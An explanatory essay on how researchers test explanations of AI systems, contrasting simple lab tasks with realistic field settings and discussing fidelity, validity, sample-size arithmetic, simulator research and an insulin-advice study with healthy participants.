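# Simple and realistic test settings for explanations of AI: experimental control and external validity

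## What it means to test an explanation in a simple or a realistic setting

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation is information that a person receives about why an AI system gave an output, or about how the system behaves in general. For example, a program that examines a photograph of a mole and suggests melanoma might add a coloured overlay marking the pixels that weighed most in the suggestion, or a short list of features such as an irregular border. Researchers have devised many ways to produce explanations, but finding out whether the explanations help anyone usually takes an experiment.

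Researchers can test an AI's explanations in a simple setting or a realistic one. Suppose the explanations accompany medical advice. A researcher could recruit lay people online, invent patients, and measure whether the explanations help participants predict what the AI will recommend. Or the researcher could take the same explanations to a clinic and watch doctors use them on their usual cases. The online test is quick and cheap, and the researcher decides what every participant sees. The clinic test is harder to run and interpret, because doctors are few and busy, their patients differ in many ways at once, and a change in the doctors' diagnoses could have several causes, but its participants are the people who will have to work with the system.

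Researchers have run both kinds of test. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), lay participants judged whether aliens with imaginary physical traits were healthy or sick. The researchers chose aliens so that no participant would know more about the subject than any other. They also removed every mention of AI and presented the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher", because differences in how far people trust AI would have made the results harder to interpret. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports two studies. In one, doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin disease with an AI model as a second opinion. In the other, 104 lay people, most of them university staff or students, did a simulated task.

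### Use case, fidelity and faithfulness

A use case is the combination of task, people, system and setting in which somebody tests or uses an explanation. Fidelity is how closely the use case of a test matches the real one. The alien clinic has low fidelity to a hospital, while the dermatology study comes much closer. The term is common in research on simulators, and the argument that low fidelity can be an advantage also comes from that field.

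Many papers on explainable AI also use "fidelity" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, call that property faithfulness and note that other researchers speak of "high-fidelity explanations". Faithfulness is the safer name, because a test can have much of one property and little of the other.

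An experiment by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, shows that the faithfulness of an explanation and the fidelity of a test can differ widely. The researchers gave 200 people computer-generated line graphs. Each graph contained a peak or valley that decided whether it belonged to Class A or Class B, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked the stretch of the line that supposedly drove an AI's decision, and participants had to predict that decision. The researchers used no actual AI but wrote the decisions into the data, which let them set faithfulness exactly. The marked stretch overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. The 100% group therefore saw fully faithful explanations in a test with very low fidelity to any workplace. Conversely, a hospital could test LIME and SHAP, two popular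 methods that explain a complex model through a simplified approximation of it, with its own doctors and patients. That test would have high fidelity, but the faithfulness of the explanations would be unknown.

### The parts of fidelity

People often call a test "high-fidelity" or "low-fidelity" without saying in what respect. Lamé and Dixon-Woods (2020), in *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety*, object to this habit in medical simulation. One of their examples is a chicken breast, which instructors use to teach doctors to reach blood vessels under ultrasound guidance. It doesn't look or feel like a human body, but it reproduces the effect of ultrasound, which is what the lesson needs, better than an expensive manikin does.

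Tests of explanations have parts of this kind too. For an AI system that diagnoses skin disease, the extremes might look like this:

| Part of the use case | Simple version | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Task and the person's goal | Predict what the AI will diagnose | Decide on a diagnosis and a treatment |
| Participants | Lay people from an online panel | Dermatologists |
| Data | Invented patients | Photographs and records from the clinic |
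| AI system | Outputs that the researcher wrote in advance | The model that the clinic runs |
| Stakes | A small payment | A patient's health |
| Measures | Share of predictions that match the AI's output | Missed cancers, needless biopsies, time per case |
| Surroundings | A web page, one case after another | A consulting room, with interruptions |

A researcher can set each row separately, and in practice some studies are realistic on one row and simple on another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used novices. Fifteen used an actual AI system and seven simulated one, so at least thirteen paired a working AI with novices. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to what the participants knew about.

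Researchers who test explanations with real professionals still have many other design choices to make. Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had fraud analysts review online purchases with and without explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, used the same company and analysts but changed other parts of the design. They lowered the share of fraudulent purchases in the test from an artificial 50% to the actual 15%, scored decisions by how much money they would cost the merchant rather than by the number of correct answers, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they could in their ordinary work.

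A task can look realistic even when participants have no stake in the outcome, which is easy to overlook. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of participants who decided on college admissions though they had no such role in real life. People without a stake, interest or experience in a task put in less effort, so their behaviour is doubtful evidence of how admissions officers would behave. Stakes also affect over-reliance, or following an AI's advice when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth the effort, as with an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

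How realistic a test needs to be depends on what the researcher wants to know. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, compared test environments for teams of people and AI agents. They suggest that basic research on what makes an agent seem like a trusted teammate may need sophisticated agents and close teamwork, but only a moderately relevant task. A trial of one product for one job may need sophisticated agents, close teamwork and a highly relevant task. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* contains a stricter version of this idea, that a simulation counts as high-fidelity only in relation to a research question. In medical simulation, according to *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation*, Hamstra and colleagues propose replacing the word "fidelity" with "physical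 resemblance" and "functional task alignment", the latter meaning roughly that the simulation calls for the right actions. The word is probably too well established to drop, but a claim that a test has high fidelity means little unless the researcher specifies what is realistic, such as the data or the participants.

### Control, reliability and validity

Simplifying gives a researcher experimental control, the ability to fix or vary conditions so that a difference in results has one likely cause. Baer and colleagues kept the colour, smoothness and general look of their heatmaps the same in all four groups and moved only the marked stretch, so a difference between the groups most likely came from faithfulness. The groups did differ. Participants predicted 69% of the decisions correctly with fully faithful explanations, 62.5% at the 85% level, and 54% and 52.5% at the two lowest levels, where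 guessing would have given 50%. The difference between the top two groups was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement is consistent and a study gives the same result when somebody repeats it. Two of the researchers independently sorted the 200 participants' written accounts of the AI's rule into "correct", "incorrect" and "none", and agreed on 173 before discussing the rest.

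Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the explanation caused the measured effect. Realism does not guarantee it. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. They judged it better with an AI system that explained its predictions, but no condition offered the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come from the predictions alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues list four things that a convincing test needs: a real task with the measures that matter in that job, real data, real users, and a sound way of isolating what the explanations add. The first three are parts of fidelity. The fourth depends mostly on comparison groups and sample size, and an online study with invented patients can satisfy it.

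Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, such as understanding. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' top group who predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions correctly, only 12 could name the rule behind the decisions. Nine named a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Those eleven may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, or they may have grasped it but been unable to describe it, since a shape in an abstract graph is hard to put into words. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

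External validity is how far a finding holds for other people, tasks, systems, measures and settings. Baer and colleagues tested university graduates reading abstract graphs. Their result might not hold for cardiologists reading heart traces, because expertise could make up for a poor explanation or worsen its effects.

Ecological validity is the part of external validity that concerns the conditions of ordinary life and work. A finding that carries over from heatmaps in one online experiment to written explanations in another gains some external validity, but no ecological validity until somebody checks it where people use such systems. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces the term to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it much more narrowly for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object in the environment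 to which it points. Psychologists have since applied it to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and whole theories, often without a definition, and some treat it as a synonym for external validity. Holleman and colleagues think that calls for more ecological validity do little good, and that researchers should name the particular context of interest. They draw on Brunswik's idea of representative design, in which researchers state the conditions to which they want to generalise and then show how the experiment represents them. For explanations of medical advice, a researcher could name "dermatologists in an outpatient clinic, with ten minutes per patient" instead of "the real world".

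### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

Most researchers who describe how they tested an explanation use a classification from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that their field judged explanations largely by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and what the participants do.

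At the application-grounded level, domain experts do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the disease the system was built for. The researcher then checks whether the explanations lead to more errors caught, new facts found or less discrimination. This level is the most demanding because it takes experts' time and careful experimental design. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it to anyone with a concrete application in mind, since it directly tests what the system is for. They also propose a baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task.

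Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but gives them a simplified task that preserves the essence of the application. Lay people can do it, which makes participants cheaper and easier to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate for general questions about the quality of explanations. To learn which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure, for instance, a researcher might use an abstract task and hold its overall complexity constant. They give three example experiments:

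- In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an explanation and the output, and say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output.

Pinto and Paquette's questionnaire illustrates forward and counterfactual simulation. It concerns a model that detects when students "game" algebra software, that is, get through the exercises by exploiting the program instead of learning. The questionnaire shows five consecutive student actions as a grid of blue and white cells, next to the patterns that the model associates with gaming. For forward simulation, participants answer whether the model would label these actions as gaming and which pattern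 matches. For counterfactual simulation, they are told the label and choose the one change that would reverse it, such as adding a certain feature to the second action.

The three experiments measure different things. In Pinto and Paquette's view, a forced choice roughly measures whether an explanation agrees with people's intuition, and people could choose a smooth but unfaithful explanation. To succeed at forward simulation, participants need an explanation that is both faithful and understandable. But if the model is simple enough, a participant can match patterns mechanically without knowing what the model is for.

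Forward simulation is also a proxy task, meaning a task that stands in for the one that matters, and researchers disagree about its worth. Baer and colleagues regard prediction as a minimum requirement because they think explanations that cannot support it under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that people at work rarely have to predict a model's output, and they doubt that the skill is either necessary or sufficient for making good decisions. They seem right to doubt that it is necessary. A doctor who already has the AI's diagnosis needs to judge whether to believe it, and an explanation could help by exposing an absurd reason, even if the doctor still couldn't predict the next diagnosis.

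Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without testing it on people. One such measure is the number of features a model uses, on the assumption that people find shorter explanations easier. This avoids the time, money and ethical approval that even a simple study with lay people requires. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once experiments with people have already shown that a class of models is understandable. A researcher can then show that a new model of that class predicts better, or is sparser, than the alternatives. They also consider it appropriate for methods that are not yet mature and for cases in which experiments on people would be unethical. The main difficulty is choosing the measure, and they treat which measures suit which applications as an open question.

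They meant the levels to inform one another. Real tasks should reveal which factors matter, such as time pressure and the user's expertise, and simplified tasks can then isolate those factors one at a time. They also imagined a large matrix of real tasks and explanation methods that would help predict which method suits a new task.

They mainly advise researchers to match their claim to the type of evaluation. A researcher who claims to have found a better way of optimising a class of models can rely on formal measures, but one who claims to help with a particular application should test in that application or in an experiment with people on a closely related task. The second option relaxes the requirement, and they leave open how closely related the task must be. Research on human-computer interaction has a similar rule. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation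 Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, credit Dan Olsen with the argument that evaluation should follow from the claim, which a researcher can spell out as the situations, tasks and users it covers. But in 37 publications on tools for responsible AI development, they found that most evaluations tested whether people could use the tool easily, and few tested whether it changed how anyone developed AI, which was usually its purpose.

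Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels do not line up with low and high fidelity, which their classification does not mention. They describe the levels as running from task-relevant to general. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reproduces their diagram with a caption on which closeness to human needs and cost both rise from bottom to top, which can suggest a scale of realism. But the application-grounded level explicitly includes experts who do a simpler or partial task, which saves time and makes it easier to find willing experts. A dermatologist who sorts cropped photographs for twenty minutes is therefore at the same level as one who sees patients all day. A formal measure that a researcher computes on a hospital's own model and records is at the lowest level, although it involves a real system and real data. Baer and colleagues' experiment had neither, but it is one level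 higher because people took part.

Later researchers have drawn the lines in different places. Jesus and colleagues separate the two levels that involve people by the task alone, so a study with a simplified task is human-grounded. By that criterion, the test in which a dermatologist sees cropped photographs counts as human-grounded. Amarasinghe and colleagues reserve the application-grounded level for experts in the intended deployment context, which would also exclude that test. The skin-disease studies are easier to classify because the researchers changed the participants and the task together, giving experts a real task in one study and lay people a simulated task in the other. But if the two studies produce different results for an explanation, we cannot tell from the labels whether the people or the task made the difference.

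## The argument for simple tasks, from simulator research

Researchers often test explanations on lay people with invented cases because it is cheap, but some also think it produces better evidence. In *Evaluating XAI* (explainable AI), Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) advise that a use case need not have high fidelity, because low fidelity allows more experimental control and potentially a more valid and reliable evaluation. They therefore tested explanations of insulin advice on healthy people instead of diabetes patients.

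In support, they cite a book chapter by Nancy Cooke and Steven Shope on designing a "synthetic task environment". The chapter is about simulators for research on human performance, not explanations of AI. It appeared in *Scaled Worlds* (Schiflett, Elliott and colleagues, 2004), a collection on simulations that could bridge the gap between internal and external validity.

### Synthetic tasks, scaled worlds and microworlds

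Nancy Cooke and colleagues define a synthetic task in a report to the US Air Force on their research from 2001 to 2003. Their definition, taken from Martin, Lyon and Schreiber, is that researchers construct the task "by systematic abstraction from a corresponding real-world task". Doing it should use some of the same mental skills as the real task. A synthetic task environment is a setting, usually software with several scenarios, for running a set of such tasks.

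Researchers wanted something between artificial laboratory tasks, which may have little to do with real work, and field studies, where they control almost nothing. A simulator that copies the workplace in detail doesn't necessarily provide this. Hess, MacMillan and colleagues, in *From Cognitive Task Analysis to Simulation*, observe that the military's high-fidelity simulators often end up as complicated as the environments they imitate, so researchers who use them have the same difficulty separating causes as they would in the field.

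Cooke's environment imitates the ground control of a Predator drone. One participant flies the aircraft, one operates the camera and one plans the route, and together they photograph targets. Each sees different information, so they must tell each other what they know over headsets. Cooke and colleagues kept this need to coordinate because they wanted to study how teams think. They replaced the Predator's controls with a simpler interface that participants can learn in an hour and a half. The experimenters can also add noise to a communication channel or cut it off, which they could not do on a real mission.

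Hess and colleagues followed a similar process for weapons directors, who guide fighter aircraft from a radar plane. They interviewed experts and learned that a good team makes "contracts" before a mission, such as who takes over an aircraft when it goes to refuel. Their simulation therefore lets team members discuss beforehand how to divide the work, and take over tasks from an overloaded colleague. It also has several types of aircraft, enemy missiles and air bases for resupply, but the console is a map with buttons and a simple email system.

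The neighbouring terms overlap a good deal. *Microworld Experimentation with Teams* (Cooke and Gorman, 2013) uses "scaled worlds" and "microworlds" for test beds that simulate a team's task. Psychologists who study problem solving also use "microworld" for simulations with a single participant. In one called Lohhausen, participants spent ten hours playing the mayor of a small town over ten simulated years. The simulated town had more than 2,000 variables.

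These environments differ in what they keep. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, quote three dimensions from a 2002 paper by Gray:

- Tractability is higher when participants need less training before they can use the simulation.
- Correspondence is high when the simulation reproduces many aspects of one task environment, and low when it reproduces one aspect that many task environments share.
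- Engagement is the degree to which participants agree to take the simulation seriously.

Cooke's drone task is fairly tractable and has moderate correspondence. A test in which lay people predict an AI's outputs from abstract graphs is more tractable, but has very low correspondence and probably low engagement.

Cooke and colleagues think that a synthetic task environment can offer the best of the laboratory and the field, but that a bad one may offer the worst of both, with poor control and low fidelity. They also object to calling their environments low-fidelity, because these typically have high fidelity to the task and low fidelity to the equipment. Their position is narrower than the one van der Waa and colleagues draw from Cooke's work. It supports cutting whatever is irrelevant to the research question, but not the view that a less realistic test is generally more valid. It doesn't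 justify simplifying the task itself, which researchers do when they ask participants to predict an AI's output instead of making a decision.

### What a researcher gains by simplifying

Still, there are good reasons to expect a simple test to be more informative in some respects. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether explanations help people decide when to reject an AI's diagnosis. In a simplified task, she can give everyone the same cases and the same advice and vary only the explanation, which removes rival causes and so improves internal validity. A hospital can achieve much of this control by randomly assigning which doctors see explanations, because differences between doctors and patients then tend to even out. But random assignment doesn't stop doctors in the two groups from discussing cases with each other, and it doesn't let the researcher change one property of an explanation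 while keeping the rest the same.

An invented task also has a known right answer. A real patient's true diagnosis may take months to emerge, and experts may disagree about it. When the researcher writes the rule that determines whether an imaginary patient is sick, every decision can be scored as right or wrong. This improves construct validity, because the score measures accuracy rather than agreement with a fallible expert. The researcher can also decide when the AI is wrong, which makes over-reliance easier to measure.

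Uniform prior knowledge among participants also helps with construct validity. A participant who knows medicine may predict a medical AI's output without looking at the explanation, so a test of what people learned from explanations would partly measure what they already knew. Van der Waa and colleagues chose healthy participants partly because diabetes patients vary in their knowledge of the disease and often have misconceptions about it. Participants with similar knowledge also tend to have similar scores, which makes an effect easier to detect.

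Repeating trials mainly makes scores more reliable. One decision is a noisy measure of ability, and the noise partly cancels out over many decisions. By a standard formula, if scores on a single trial have a reliability of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total over ten comparable trials has a reliability of 0.81. Long simulations are prone to this noise. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, note that a single run produces a single score, which critics have called "one-item-testing". A simple task also makes it easier for another laboratory to repeat the whole study with identical cases.

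Finally, a researcher can recruit more participants when the task doesn't require experts. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, so a repetition of the study is more likely to give the same result. The benefit is easy to calculate for a comparison of two groups:

*n* ≈ 16 × *s*² / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, *d* is the difference between the group averages that the researcher wants to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average and whose square is the variance. With *n* people in each group, a study has 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if there is one. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 to the 80% power.

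Suppose explanations raise the average share of correct decisions from 70% to 75%, a difference of 5 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the researcher needs 16 × 400 / 25 = 256 people per group. If a simpler task with more uniform participants reduces the standard deviation to 10 points, the researcher needs only 16 × 100 / 25 = 64 per group. The total for two groups falls from 512 people to 128. Few researchers could recruit 512 dermatologists, and even 128 would be hard.

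But simplifying the task reduces the number of participants needed only if the effect stays large enough. If the simpler task also halves the effect, from 5 points to 2.5, the researcher again needs 256 people per group. This could easily happen if, for instance, the explanations help mainly by reminding experts of something they know.

Simplification doesn't guarantee a small spread either. Cooke and colleagues compared ten teams that sat together with ten whose members sat apart, and found no effect on performance. By the same formula, ten teams per group are enough to detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations, so the experiments could have missed a moderate disadvantage. The researchers noticed large differences between teams, which they attributed to members' characteristics, such as working memory, and tried to control for these better in their second experiment.

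Some of the gains also conflict. The cheapest way to find many participants is to recruit them online, but van der Waa and colleagues warn that the quality of online results is often unclear, and they recommend using a room without distractions when possible. Each of their experiments had 45 people divided among three conditions, so it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. None of the gains directly improves external validity. Simulator researchers rely on a further claim for that, about which kinds of fidelity matter.

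### Physical and psychological fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the look, sound and behaviour of the real equipment and surroundings. Psychological fidelity is how closely it reproduces the demands on perception and thought. A flight simulator with a perfect replica of the cockpit but no decisions to make would have high physical fidelity and low psychological fidelity. Cooke's drone task has low physical fidelity because it looks nothing like a Predator's ground station, but its psychological fidelity is high because it requires a similar kind of coordination.

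Designers of training simulators used to assume that more realism meant better training. Doozandeh (2020) describes how numerous projects with low-fidelity simulations cast doubt on this. The usual explanation comes from theories of transfer, which means using something learned in one situation in another. According to one theory, a skill transfers when the two situations share specific cues and responses, while a rival theory says they need to share underlying principles. Neither theory requires the situations to look alike. For example, to study how people catch a ball in virtual reality, a researcher needs realistic ball movement and accurate depth information, but the ball can be a plain sphere. Salas, Bowers and colleagues, whom Cooke cites, argue that a realistic appearance may determine whether users accept a simulator, but not necessarily whether it succeeds in training or research.

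Psychological fidelity is harder to see than physical fidelity, so researchers have to check for it. Vine and colleagues compared expert surgeons' eye movements in a virtual operation and a real one. In the real operation, the surgeons looked at more places for shorter periods, perhaps because of stress and distractions that the simulator lacked. Cooke and colleagues wanted to test experienced Predator crews on their drone task, but the war in Iraq made crews especially hard to get, so they tested five other experienced teams. The highest scorers included a team of the laboratory's own experimenters, who knew how to "game" the system, and a team with a lot of experience of internet video games. High scores may therefore have partly reflected skill at the simulation, and it remained unclear whether skilled drone operators would do well.

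The evidence about training also supports simple tests of explanations less than it might seem to. A training simulator succeeds if people who practise on it do better at work, and an instructor can eventually observe whether they do. An experiment on explanations succeeds if a difference between two groups in the test would also appear between similar groups at work, but researchers may never check this. A cheap simulator could teach surgeons a useful movement and still mislead researchers about which of two explanations surgeons would find more helpful.

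Psychological fidelity is still a useful idea for checking whether a simple test makes participants use the explanation for the same kind of thinking as the real task does. A doctor with an AI adviser compares the AI's reason with what she knows about the disease and the patient. A lay person who reads about an imaginary disease has nothing to compare it with. He can learn the pattern in the AI's advice or judge whether the explanation sounds coherent, but these are different mental tasks. Ten minutes of teaching about the disease might close that gap, but a more realistic picture of the patient would not help.

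### Experiments that are not meant to resemble life

Some psychologists think worry about resemblance is often misplaced. In a 1983 article, Douglas Mook argued that critics who call an experiment artificial often assume that its author wanted to generalise from the laboratory to life. Many experimenters instead want to test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory. If the prediction fails, that counts against the theory, however odd the setting.

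Mook described four cases in which an artificial setting is acceptable or even preferable. The researcher may want to know whether something can happen, not whether it usually does. A theory may predict what should happen in the laboratory. A phenomenon may appear even under unnatural conditions that should prevent it, which shows how powerful it is. The laboratory may also create conditions with no real-life counterpart that are still informative.

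Simple tests of explanations can be valuable because they can refute general theories. Suppose the theory is that people who see the reasons for an AI's advice will always notice when the advice is wrong. A single experiment with an imaginary disease could refute it, if participants follow bad advice despite an explanation that plainly shows the mistake. The disease needn't be real, because the theory has no exception for imaginary diseases. Baer and colleagues' case for prediction as a minimum requirement is partly similar, though it also requires generalising from an easy task to a harder one.

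The strongest reply accepts Mook's logic but denies that it covers most of the research people use it to defend. In *Unjustified Generalization*, Inbar agrees that artificiality is no problem when researchers are interested in a psychological mechanism or in proving that something can happen. But he argues that research is often interesting because of a real-world problem. His example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. Leading researchers on the subject told the US Supreme Court that test scores and grades often underestimate students' ability. Inbar points out that stereotype threat would be much less interesting if it existed only in particular laboratory settings.

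Inbar's reply seems to apply to most research on explanations. The field exists because people will use AI systems to make decisions, and its papers typically begin by mentioning medicine, credit or criminal justice. Mook's defence can justify using a simple task to show that a certain kind of explanation can mislead people, but researchers need other support to claim that it will mislead radiologists, or that another kind will help them, because those claims are about the world outside the laboratory.

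General evidence about laboratory findings gives some support for using simple tasks, but not much. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics in 1999 and found a lot of agreement. Greg Mitchell later repeated the comparison on a larger sample and found that agreement varied considerably between areas of psychology. So a finding from an artificial setting can still be useful, but good average agreement across psychology is weak evidence about a new subject such as explanations of AI. In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) respond to colleagues who favoured natural settings for memory research, arguing that realistic methods do not ensure that findings generalise.

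### When simplifying removes the cause

Simplifying a task can also remove what the researcher wants to study. Psychologists who study complex problem solving have long argued about this. They adopted microworlds partly because, as Funke explains, IQ tests predicted performance poorly outside academic settings, and they wanted to observe people working on problems more like those of ordinary life. But the early simulations were hard to score reliably, and researchers couldn't control how participants' existing knowledge affected the results.

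Some researchers therefore simplified the simulations, for much the same reasons that researchers give for simple tests of explanations. They replaced one large microworld with about nine to twelve "minimal complex systems". Each has at most three inputs and three outputs and takes less than five minutes. The systems are fictional, so prior knowledge doesn't help. The scores are highly reliable.

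Süß and Kretzschmar think that this gain came with a loss of validity. Participants can work out every minimal system by changing one input at a time and watching what happens. That strategy is not enough for a realistic simulation with many variables, delayed effects and changes that happen by themselves, where people need knowledge of the subject to form sensible hypotheses. They also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, in which performance correlated with general intelligence at 0.58 for minimal systems but only 0.34 for realistic simulations.

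Part of this difference probably comes from reliability, since noisy scores correlate less with other measures. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so for reliability to explain the whole difference, the realistic simulations would have to be only about a third as reliable as the minimal ones ((0.34 / 0.58)² ≈ 0.34). In one study that Süß and Kretzschmar describe, scores on a realistic simulation correlated at 0.49 with scores a year later, which suggests that its reliability was higher than that. So the minimal systems probably measure something different, and closer to what an intelligence test measures.

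Their own two studies show the role of prior knowledge more directly. In the first, 137 students managed a simulated shirt factory, and those who already knew more about the subject tended to do better. In the second, 152 students managed a simulated forest, and general knowledge of forestry made no difference. The designers of the forest simulation had tried to reduce the influence of prior knowledge, so a researcher who had run only that study might have wrongly concluded that knowledge is unimportant for solving complex problems.

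Simplifying a task may also remove the reactions people have when they are overwhelmed. Dörner and Funke describe an "emergency reaction" in people overwhelmed by a complex system: they reflect less, act hastily, take more risks and stop testing their ideas. A researcher is unlikely to see this in participants operating a simple ticket machine. Doctors with an AI adviser and a full waiting room might react similarly and stop reading the explanations, but a participant with one case on the screen and no time limit has little reason to do so.

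Greiff and colleagues reported in 2015 that minimal systems predicted school grades better than the shirt factory did. In *When Less Is Less* (2017), Funke, Fischer and Holt call this an overgeneralisation based on an inappropriate analysis. Süß and Kretzschmar add that the comparison was uneven, because it tested what students had learned about the minimal systems but measured only how well they ran the factory. The advantage of realism also looks modest in a study of police officers that they cite, where performance on realistic simulations accounted for 3.9% of the variation in job performance beyond what the other measures explained, compared with 7.3% for intelligence tests.

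Prior knowledge is probably the riskiest thing to remove from tests of explanations of AI. If explanations help experts mainly by letting them spot reasons that conflict with what they know, a test in which everyone is equally ignorant will show little benefit. Such a test could also overstate the benefit, if novices learn from explanations what experts already know. To address the general problem of what to keep, Cooke and colleagues propose identifying which features of the real situation matter for the research question and reproducing those faithfully. But they acknowledge that doing so across different workplaces would amount to a theory of tasks. Researchers on explanations don't have such a theory.

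A researcher can still test a suspected cause by building it into a simple task. She could teach half of her lay participants facts about an imaginary disease, then show explanations to half of those she taught and half of those she didn't. If explanations helped only the participants she had taught, she would have good evidence that prior knowledge matters, and a reason to test experts before drawing conclusions about them. She would need more participants to compare four groups instead of two.

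## Insulin advice for imagined patients

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and the right dose for a meal depends on circumstances such as planned exercise. A wrong dose can cause short-term or long-term harm. Van der Waa and colleagues asked healthy people to imagine having the disease and to choose doses with the help of a fictitious AI system. In each situation, the system advised a higher or lower dose than usual.

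The researchers compared two styles of explanation with advice given without an explanation. A rule-based explanation states the threshold behind the advice. In one illustration, the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if it were above 30. An example-based explanation describes two past situations, such as a lower dose proving correct yesterday at 7 degrees and a normal dose proving correct two months ago at 31 degrees.

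They expected rules to improve understanding, because rules state the threshold outright, and they expected better understanding to improve decisions. They expected examples to be more persuasive, because examples remind people of the system's past successes, and they expected persuasion to harm decisions when the advice was wrong. They recommend that other researchers also define what an explanation should achieve and draw a diagram of the expected causes and effects, so that a failed prediction is evidence against a stated theory.

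Because of this theory, they measured understanding, persuasion and decisions separately. A patient may follow advice because she knows when it is reliable, or because a success story reassured her. Counting how often she follows it does not show which reason applies.

### What the researchers simplified

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the study is human-grounded. It simplifies the real use case in four main ways:

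- **The advice had only two values.** A real system would recommend a specific dose or a range. With two values, novices could take part without learning what particular doses do, and each explanation had only one alternative to contrast with the advice.
- **The researchers wrote the explanations themselves.** They wanted to test typical rules and examples rather than the output of one algorithm. They revised the design after feedback from experts, so that neither style would have an advantage in presentation.
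- **The participants did not have diabetes.** Besides avoiding patients' uneven knowledge, this suited an exploratory study that was not about diabetes in particular.
- **The system followed a few fixed rules.** The researchers wanted to check the effects that people attribute to rules and examples, which did not require a working dose adviser.

The researchers kept some realism where they thought it would motivate participants. Participants read a short story about a patient, and the factors in the advice came from a Dutch book on diabetes and an interview with a patient.

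Because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, they also had to assume that a real method could identify the one relevant factor and the alternative the user has in mind. They acknowledge both assumptions. Their rules matched the system exactly, so the experiments tested explanations more faithful than many real ones would be.

The participants varied more than one would expect from the argument for using healthy people. Sixteen of the 90 had a close friend or relative with diabetes and one had encountered it at work, although the instructions excluded such people. The researchers kept them because they answered questions about diabetes no better than the others. Ages ranged from 18 to 64 and education from lower vocational to university, because the researchers wanted to represent everyone who might get diabetes. This variety makes the sample more like the patient population, but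 it probably also increased the spread of scores.

Six factors determined the correct dose. Three others (water, caffeine and mood) were fillers with no effect. The system used the correct thresholds in the experiment on understanding and a partly wrong set in the experiment on decisions:

| Factor | Effect on dose | Correct threshold | Partly wrong set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | Lower | More than 1 unit | Same |
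| Planned exercise | Lower | More than 17 minutes | More than 20 minutes |
| Physical health | Lower | Diarrhoea and nausea | Same |
| Sleep | Higher | Less than 6 hours | Same |
| Temperature | Higher | Above 26 °C | Above 31 °C |
| Expected tension | Higher | Above "a little tense" | Above "quite tense" |

With fixed rules, the researchers always knew which dose was right, what the system would advise and which factor was responsible.

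### What people learned about the system

Forty-five people took part in the experiment on understanding, in three groups of 15. They began with 18 learning trials. In each trial, they saw the values of three factors and the system's advice, and two of the groups also saw an explanation. They then chose a dose. Nobody told them to study the explanations, because the researchers think that drawing attention to them can produce effects that would not occur in ordinary use. The participants then saw 30 new situations without advice. For each one, they predicted what the system would advise and named the factor that would determine that advice.

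People who had seen rules named the decisive factor more often than people in the other two groups. The *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect, was below 0.001. Examples were no better than no explanation (*p* = 0.796). The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (*p* = 0.264).

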